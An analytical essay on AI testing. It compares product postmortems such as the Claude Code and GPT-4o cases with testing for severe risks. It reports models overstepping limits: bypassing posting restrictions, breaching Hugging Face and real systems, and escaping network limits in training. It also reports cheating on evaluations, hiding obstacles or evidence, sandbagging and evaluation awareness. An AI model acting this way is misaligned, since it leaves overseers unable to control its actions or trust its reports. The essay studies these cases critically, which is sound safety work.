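Anthropic then promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing of its live systems. In March 2026, complaints started again, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes to the product around the model.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort, which controls how long the model reasons, from high to medium. At high effort Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Internal tests had shown that medium effort was much faster on most tasks and slightly less intelligent, and Anthropic accepted that loss. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, and on 7 April it restored the higher default. (A developer who looked only at which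 setting people used might have concluded that they were happy with medium.)

The second change, on 26 March, affected sessions left idle for more than an hour. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that its reasons for each edit remain available. Anthropic wanted to clear the old reasoning once, when the user came back, to make resuming faster and cheaper, but a bug made the program clear it again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less of its earlier reasoning, and users saw it repeat itself and make odd tool choices.

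This bug got past human and automated code reviews, tests of individual pieces of code and of the whole program, and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

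Idle sessions were normal for some customers, although Anthropic describes them as a corner case. Willison (2026) reports in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he had 11 idle sessions open and estimates that he spent more time prompting in them than in new ones.

Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. The reviewer found the bug when it used the newer model Opus 4.7 and had access to the related code, but not when it used Opus 4.6. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug, which Anthropic already knew about, and the company did not report how often the reviewer raises false alarms on sound code.

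The third change came with the release of Opus 4.7 on 16 April. Because that model tends to write at length, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had found no regression in several weeks of internal testing. While investigating the complaints, staff ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines of the prompt to see the effect of each (ablation). One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

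Anthropic gave no sample size or margin of error for the 3% drop and did not specify whether it meant percentage points. Detecting a 3-point drop usually takes many hundreds of tasks, as calculated earlier, so the earlier tests could have missed it even if they covered the right kind of work. The later finding could also be partly luck, since checking many lines against many evaluations creates many chances of a false positive. Luck is less likely because the drop appeared with two models, but the two results are not fully independent if both models attempted the same tasks. Anthropic didn't need strong evidence to act, because removing one instruction has little downside.

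### What recurs and what differs

The repair times below run from the start of each fault to the fix on the company's own platform. For GPT-4o, the time starts at the full rollout.

| | GPT-4o, 2025 | Claude serving faults, 2025 | Claude Code, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Several training changes merged into one update | Wrong routing, a server misconfiguration, rewritten token-selection code | Lower default effort, a bug that discarded reasoning, a length limit |
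| Tests | Offline evaluations, expert testing, A/B test | Benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks, canary releases | Internal evaluations, code review, software tests, staff use |
| Results | Good scores, approving users, some uneasy testers | No clear sign of the faults | A small loss at lower effort, no sign of the other two problems |
| Who noticed | OpenAI, from early use and feedback | Users | Users |
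| Time to repair | About 4 days | 8 to 42 days | 34, 15 and 4 days |

Changes appear to have interacted in all three cases. OpenAI suspects that its training changes did, the new load balancing made an existing routing fault much worse, and Anthropic found that the length limit did harm in combination with other prompt changes. Testing each change separately can miss such effects. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's replies are flattering, and either of two changes alone raises this to 6%, but both together raise it to 20%. Adding either change to the old version raises the rate by only one point, while removing either from the combined version (ablation) lowers it by 14 points. Ablation is therefore better at finding interactions, but it still requires a test that measures flattery, and OpenAI evaluated its combined model without one.

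Nor can a developer try every combination. Ten changes form 45 pairs and 1,023 possible combinations of one or more.

Both of Anthropic's cases involved faults outside the model. The Claude Code changes did not affect Anthropic's API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude, so an outsider who ran a benchmark through it that spring would have found nothing wrong. In the GPT-4o case, the fault was in the model itself because OpenAI had changed its training, and the only lasting fix was to bring back the earlier version.

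The tests also tended to miss the condition in which the fault appeared, such as a session resumed after an hour. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that Anthropic's evaluations and staff use caught none of the three Claude Code problems. That overstates the first case, because Anthropic's tests did detect that medium effort, the new default, was slightly less intelligent. The company misjudged how much its customers would mind. More test cases would not have corrected that mistake, but trying the new default on some users first might have.

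User reports were important in every case, though they revealed the problem much faster for GPT-4o. Its one conspicuous fault reached all users within two days, and people could compare screenshots. Anthropic's faults each affected a different group of users at a different time, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. Many users also couldn't tell whether a bad answer came from a fault or from the model's ordinary unreliability.

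In the GPT-4o case, people who rated single replies tended to approve of them, while people who had used the model for a few days, or had seen what it told others, complained. A developer who doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of feedback could easily give too much weight to the ratings, which are far more numerous and easier to count.

These failures had different causes, so they need different remedies. A test for sycophancy, for example, would not have helped with misrouted requests. After the Claude Code case, Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the same build as the public, that it would run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and that it would gradually release any change that might make the model less intelligent.

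### GPT-6.1 Astra, a release that tests stopped

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public case of tests stopping a release, but OpenAI has not confirmed everything the press reported.

The confirmed details come from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it reported its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). She also said it had improved on "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*). In a statement to CNBC, she said OpenAI has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users (reproduced in Israel National News, *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*).

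The stronger claims, about deception and unsafe use of outside tools, come from the Wall Street Journal's report. Jain told the newspaper that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the report did not name the evaluations. None of these accounts gives the scores or the acceptable level, so readers can't tell whether the model failed badly or narrowly.

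In April 2025 OpenAI had no test for the behaviour that went wrong, but by September 2026 it had several for the kind of behaviour that worried it in GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September for the predecessor, has sections on obeying restrictions and avoiding deception, including a test with a broken search tool. OpenAI had also reported that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the new model had to match a recently improved predecessor.

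The improvement on laziness and the decline on scope may be connected, because a model that keeps going when a task gets difficult will more often reach a step that needs permission. Jain mentioned a trade-off in safety and alignment, but she did not name this one.

Besides the tests, recent events probably influenced the decision. OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face in July, another of its models had accessed an Australian health database, and the company had just paused some of its training. Under that much scrutiny, it may have held back a model that it would have released a year earlier.

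GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, about seven weeks later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the interval as time to establish stronger safeguards. This model also sometimes left known obstacles out of its reports, which OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers in a section headed "Blocker Deception". Without the results for GPT-6.1, outsiders cannot judge whether GPT-6.2 did better on the behaviour that stopped the earlier release, or whether OpenAI accepted a similar result the second time. The system card also reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out, so a good result on some of these tests is weaker evidence than it used to be.

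### An update that OpenAI released with worse scores

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. OpenAI's own tests found that the new version made more factual errors than the version of 7 October on all six of its measures, although fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the model it had used in August. Infobae gives other scores from OpenAI's report, all of which fell:

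| Measure | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of health answers, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The HealthBench tests cover questions about health, and MentalHealthBench covers mental-health situations. The 3.05-point fall on MentalHealthBench is probably real. OpenAI gives a standard error of about 0.97 for the new version. If the old version had the same standard error and the errors were independent, the standard error of the difference is 0.97 × √2, or about 1.37, so the fall is about 2.2 standard errors.

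OpenAI knew about the lower scores and went ahead with the release, so this is not a failed release in the same sense as the others. The decision may have been right, because less flattery could be worth a small loss of accuracy to most users. Some of the lost points may also reflect useful details that a shorter answer leaves out, even after the adjustment for length. But the technology site Mixed noted that OpenAI's announcement contained no comparison of how much the flattery had decreased, so outsiders can't judge whether the improvement justified the lower scores. The factual error rates appear only in a chart, without figures in the text.

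In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o without proactively announcing it because it expected the change to be subtle. After that update failed, OpenAI promised to explain known limitations when announcing even small updates. With its report on Luna, it at least partly kept that promise.

### What these accounts leave out

The companies wrote the main accounts themselves, and they choose which failures to explain and in how much detail. Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, and that it cleared old reasoning from idle sessions to reduce delays and costs for users. InfoQ quoted a commenter who suspected that the real purpose was to save Anthropic money. Both explanations could be true, and outsiders have no way to check.

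Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had become less likely to study code before editing it. This fits Anthropic's explanation and is independent evidence that the decline was real. However, a comparison over time can't separate the effects of the three changes, and the kind of work in the sessions may also have changed. Another user claimed that the length instruction was still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced its removal. InfoQ treats that user's successful workaround as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the workaround targeted five suspected problems at once, so it is weak evidence about the length instruction.

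A larger problem is that postmortems describe only the faults that tests missed. If one company produces 100 faulty updates in a year and its tests catch 95, while another produces five and its tests catch none, each could publish five postmortems describing tests that failed. Readers could not tell from these postmortems which company's tests caught most of its faults.

Published accounts also leave out faults that nobody noticed. Flattery and stray Thai characters are easy to recognise, but if an update had made a chatbot slightly worse at spotting dangerous combinations of medicines, few users would have known they had received a bad answer, and the company might never have had a reason to investigate.

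System cards occasionally mention a fault that tests caught. For example, OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models had become easier to jailbreak (trick into giving forbidden help) and adjusted their refusals before release. These examples don't show how often tests catch faults. Readers could work that out only if a company published how many candidate versions it tested, how many it changed or abandoned because of a test, and how many released versions later turned out to be faulty.

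## How product testing differs from testing for long-horizon risks

OpenAI could withdraw a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users because it still had the previous model. Long-horizon risks are severe or irreversible harms that more capable future systems might cause, and a developer can't count on undoing them. Testing for these risks has become a separate practice, although many of its tools come from product testing.

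| | Product testing | Testing for long-horizon risks |
|---|---|---|
| What testers estimate | How often the system fails its users | The most the system can do |
| Typical fault | Frequent and reversible | Rare, and possibly irreversible |
| When they need the answer | Preferably before release, but they can correct mistakes later | Before the harm can happen |
| The model's effect on the test | It usually has no reason to behave differently | It may recognise the test and behave differently |

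### Typical behaviour and the worst case

A model that succeeds at a difficult cyberattack in 2% of attempts would make a poor security product. But an attacker who can try 100 times, and can tell which attempt worked, has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Someone testing for severe risk therefore cares about something like pass@100, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, while a product tester would look at the average success rate.

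The two kinds of tester also need different versions of the system. Product testers leave the filters on, as Singapore's AI safety institute advises. Testers interested in the worst case often want them off, because someone who steals a model can remove them. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the finished model and a "railfree" version (METR, 2026), which presumably lacked the usual safeguards.

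METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes tests designed to elicit a model's full capabilities as a standard part of AI companies' safety policies. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework's 2023 version, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that no team can elicit everything internet users will find after release, so developers should leave a margin for what they missed.

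Timing also matters more in testing for long-horizon risks, because some of the harms can't be reversed. A shop whose chatbot wrongly refuses 1,000 refunds can find the conversations and pay the customers, but a developer whose model weights are copied by a thief can't undo the theft by deleting the original.

The last row of the table is the least clear-cut. A model has little reason to answer a question about refunds differently in a test, but it may have a reason to hide a goal its testers would object to, or to do badly on purpose on a test of dangerous skills (sandbagging). However, coding agents exploit flaws even in ordinary tests, so product testers can't assume that a model is simply trying to do the task.

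### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

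OpenAI has applied the Critical rule before it was sure that a model had reached the Critical threshold. On 7 August 2026 it decided that Astra, then unreleased, might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then began to monitor all use of Astra with tools and kept many Astra workloads paused until they met its strictest security standard. Monitoring alone takes roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it covers. Acting on preliminary evidence still seems right, because a false alarm delays research by some weeks, while missing a real danger could do far more harm.

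Anthropic has applied a threshold to models that it has not built yet. The threshold is for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic amended its share prospectus to say that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card covers a single model and the prospectus covers where the company's research is heading. Product testing has nothing comparable, because companies don't withdraw a product over faults they expect in its successor.

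A threshold is effective only if the people responsible act on it. An internal OpenAI group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject them, subject to oversight by a board committee. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls Anthropic's current policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Companies can also change the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the company's recent policy changes. About three months later, Anthropic said it had met the threshold.

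### Safety cases

When an AI system crosses a threshold, its developer needs safeguards and has to show that the ones it has chosen are good enough. A safety case is a structured argument that they are. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI companies did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, so that a company should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to train as well as to release.

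Anthropic's Risk Report has much the same form. It breaks its argument about misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) into eight claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and that Anthropic has not noticed. Anthropic supports this with four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It draws a weaker conclusion from each, "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the overall claim depends on how well the four combine.

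A hypothetical developer initially sees a 20% chance that a model has hidden harmful aims. It runs a test that a model without such aims always passes and a model with them passes one time in five. If the model passes, the chance of harmful aims falls to 4.8%. Passing a second, independent test of the same strength lowers it to 1%. But if every harmful model that passes the first test also passes the second, the chance stays at 4.8%.

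Anthropic lists two limitations that could weaken several lines of evidence at once. Models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and their capabilities or tendencies may change suddenly with scale. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR has questioned Anthropic's risk-report methodology but agreed that the risk is low.

OpenAI is more cautious about the term "safety case". Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. AI developers often can't reuse evidence about last year's model the way an aircraft maker can reuse years of evidence about a wing it has already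 flown.

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines say developers should penalise models that exploit flaws in their training tasks, keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter, and monitor training so that an alert pauses the run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. In November OpenAI explained how the argument has to change between stages. During training, when it knows least about a model's alignment, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. Once a model has wider access, it relies more on the model's own behaviour.

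### The argument for starting with products

Safety cases need evidence, and ordinary products supply a lot of it. One could therefore argue for putting product testing first, because product problems are observable, testers soon find out when they were wrong and improve their methods, and the same problems will recur in stronger systems.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gave an early statement of the last point. Public discussion of AI accidents had concentrated on superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals, which they thought could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They proposed studying practical faults in current machine learning and expected these faults to matter more as systems became more capable. Their running example was an office-cleaning robot, and each of their five problems now has a rough counterpart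 in products or their development:

| Problem | The robot | A recent case |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is quicker | GPT-6.1 Astra pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission |
| Reward hacking | Covers up a mess so that it can't see it | GPT-4o flattered people after OpenAI trained it partly on thumbs-up ratings |
| Scalable oversight | Can't ask about every object it might throw away | Developers can't have people read every reply, so models grade them |
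| Safe exploration | Puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet | OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face |
| Distributional shift | Uses office habits on a factory floor | People began asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice |

Amodei and colleagues named three trends that would make such problems worse: more reinforcement learning, more complex agents and environments, and more autonomy. All three have since happened. But their paper is about how to frame research, and concluding that product testing should come before work on severe risks requires a further argument.

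OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides more recent evidence for continuity, because fixing an ordinary product defect, forgetting instructions, made a powerful agent safer. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long sessions. When it trained a model to remember them better, the model also stayed aligned for longer.

### Learning from failures that can't be undone

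Developers can improve a method by learning from its failures only if they can tolerate those failures. OpenAI uses its experience with one model to argue for "iterative deployment", in which a company starts with limited use and expands as it learns. The model works on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in mathematics. During limited use by staff, it misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole session, because a series of individually acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. It then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

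This is a good example of product methods working on a more dangerous system, though one incident shows where they could fail. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on the company's internal Slack. The model also had a benchmark's instructions to submit results publicly, and it got around its restrictions to do so. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other entrants had already read it, and six successive record-breaking entries cited it. The submission contained a harmless improvement in training technique. If it had contained a password or the recipe for a toxin, closing it that quickly would still have been too late.

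One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before it took effect. A severity rating based on the damage done would depend partly on luck. An airline investigating a near miss would probably give more weight to what could have happened.

Defenders of iterative deployment can reply that it is meant to bring out small incidents like these, so that developers learn where their safeguards are weak while the stakes are still low. This is a strong reply for failures that tend to appear first in a minor form, but iterative deployment doesn't help with failures that are disastrous the first time they happen. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which kind a new model will produce.

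### Risk before release

Testing a model just before release may also be too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues that release testing suits products such as cars and toys, where the main danger is to the person who uses them. A powerful model can endanger other people while it is still inside the company, and tests just before public launch do little about that danger. Someone may steal the model, employees may misuse it, or it may pursue unintended goals during training or internal use.

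METR also argues that training a model is in one respect harder to reverse than releasing it. A company can end public access to a model or stop its staff from using it, but once the model is trained, its weights exist and could be stolen. METR therefore recommended that companies forecast capabilities before training, test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use, improve security, and disclose more about unreleased models. It still wanted companies to test before release, which it considers likely to be necessary but insufficient.

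METR counted OpenAI's Preparedness Framework among the policies that focus on release. That was a little unfair, since even the 2023 version had a separate threshold for further training, as Mowshowitz noted at the time. But OpenAI's practice lagged behind the document. In August 2026, it acknowledged that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployment and frontier training runs and had not covered every training run or other use of a model with tools.

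After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic said its own models had breached real-world systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A headline in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* puts the number of companies involved at three. In September another OpenAI model got past the company's internet restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

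In most offline tests of a product, the worst outcome is a bad score. A test for dangerous abilities has to let the model use them, often with its safeguards lowered, so a mistake in the set-up can harm people unconnected with the test. Developers need to assess whether such a test is safe before they run it.

People dispute what the Anthropic incidents show about the models. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from this, according to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz relays. A misconfiguration can explain why a model had access to a real organisation, but it doesn't settle whether the model should have realised where it was and stopped, which is the more important question for long-horizon risks. Yet misconfigured software and gaps in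 monitoring are everyday engineering faults, so the incidents also give some support to the view that competence with ordinary systems is a large part of safety.

### Past use and new abilities

Even a long record of well-monitored use may be poor evidence of how a model with new abilities will behave. OpenAI's earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, while the long-running model often kept trying. Years of logs from the older models would have made the restrictions look effective, even though no model had tested them very hard.

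Supporters of continuity answer that a model ignoring a boundary to finish its task is a familiar problem, and that testers who have seen it in weaker models at least know what to look for. I think they are right about the kind of fault but wrong about its frequency and consequences, which are what most of the evidence from product testing concerns.

Developers can also try to keep the changes between models small, so that evidence about one model applies to the next. METR relied on this in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves beyond human control. It then judged the new model to be such an increment, with no critical changes in its design, its training incentives or what it could access. Part of the evidence was METR's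 "time horizon" for the model, 2 hours 42 minutes, which fit the existing trend. The approach works as long as testers can still measure how much each model has changed.

### Why nobody could measure GPT-5.6 Sol

A 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that it does not measure how long the model can run. METR estimates it from the model's success rate on more than 100 software tasks, which take people between a few minutes and about a day.

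GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same kind of harness. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task did not allow. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but the estimate turned out to depend almost entirely on that choice:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
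| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

For example, an agent might make ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours, solving four, failing three and cheating on three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40%, so its time horizon is probably below 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above 20 hours. Discarding the three cheating attempts gives a rate of 57% (4 out of 7), but from less data.

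A customer who wanted the work done properly would choose the lowest figure, 11.3 hours. Which figure to use is less clear for someone worried about what the model could do. Without a shortcut, the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on, so its real ability probably lies between the lowest and highest figures, provided that METR caught all the cheating. If METR missed any, even 11.3 hours would be too high. Finding a shortcut may also require skill at exploiting software, which is one of the abilities that tests for severe risk measure.

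METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. That seems reasonable, but it means the evaluation's most important judgement did not come from its own test. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, and warns readers not to mistake the arrangement for formal oversight.

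### When fewer faults are worse news

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had noticed the model cheating and concealing what it had done, and had told METR, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If future models showed far fewer faults, METR might worry more, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

In product testing, a new version of a support chatbot that invents half as many refund policies is better, and the developer releases it. But the same drop in an agent's recorded deception could mean that training has made it more honest or better at hiding its deception. OpenAI reported that a model tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, and METR observed the same model reasoning about the test environment.

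Unless a developer can tell these two explanations apart, it can't show that a model has improved. METR thinks telling them apart would take deep access to a company's internal systems, which ordinary testing before release doesn't provide. Developers can also train a model to misbehave secretly and see whether their tests catch it, though this covers only the kinds of deception they have thought of. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track how often models recognise a test and set a level at which this blocks progress. They should also prevent automated graders from seeing a model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions there.

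More realistic tests help too, and replayed conversations already look much like real use to the models OpenAI has checked. But testers can't give a model a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe, so tests for the most severe harms will always differ from the real situation in a way that a capable model might notice.

### Present harms and distant ones

This work takes money and skilled people that some critics think would do more good elsewhere. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) quotes one who called fears of existential risk "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". It also quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about advanced AI with worrying about overpopulation on Mars when nobody has yet set foot there.

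OpenAI's launch rules of early 2025, which covered severe dangers but not flattery, fit the complaint about distraction. They don't prove that one concern crowded out the other, since OpenAI had the resources to address both. Ng's comparison no longer fits some risks. OpenAI and Anthropic have now had models break into real organisations, which can be studied without speculating about the distant future. The comparison is still a fair objection to detailed plans for systems that nobody knows how to build.

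Prunkl and Whittlestone think that dividing issues into near-term and long-term causes much of the trouble, because it mixes up four things that each vary by degree: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. People who use only the two labels can end up disputing claims the other side didn't make. For instance, Oren Etzioni answered Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out in reply that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on superintelligence arriving soon.

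Some of the problems that testers deal with are hard to place on a single line from near to far:

| | AI involved | Effects | Certainty | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot invents a refund policy | Current | Immediate | Well understood | Small |
| People come to rely on chatbots for major decisions | Current | Over many years | Uncertain | Possibly very large |
| A model breaches a real organisation during a test | Current | Immediate | It has happened | Serious |
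| AI research speeds up beyond human control | More advanced | Lasting | Uncertain | Extreme |

A single test result can matter for both product quality and safety. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, CEO Sam Altman described the decision as routine because the model would not have been good for users. Much of the press treated it as a safety decision. Both descriptions fit, since a model that acts without permission is annoying when it manages someone's calendar and dangerous when it can attack computer networks.

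Prunkl and Whittlestone were particularly concerned that the two labels lead researchers to neglect the lasting effects of systems that already exist. Testing has the same gap, since most A/B tests are too short to reveal growing reliance on chatbots, and OpenAI's list of severe risks has no separate category for such reliance.
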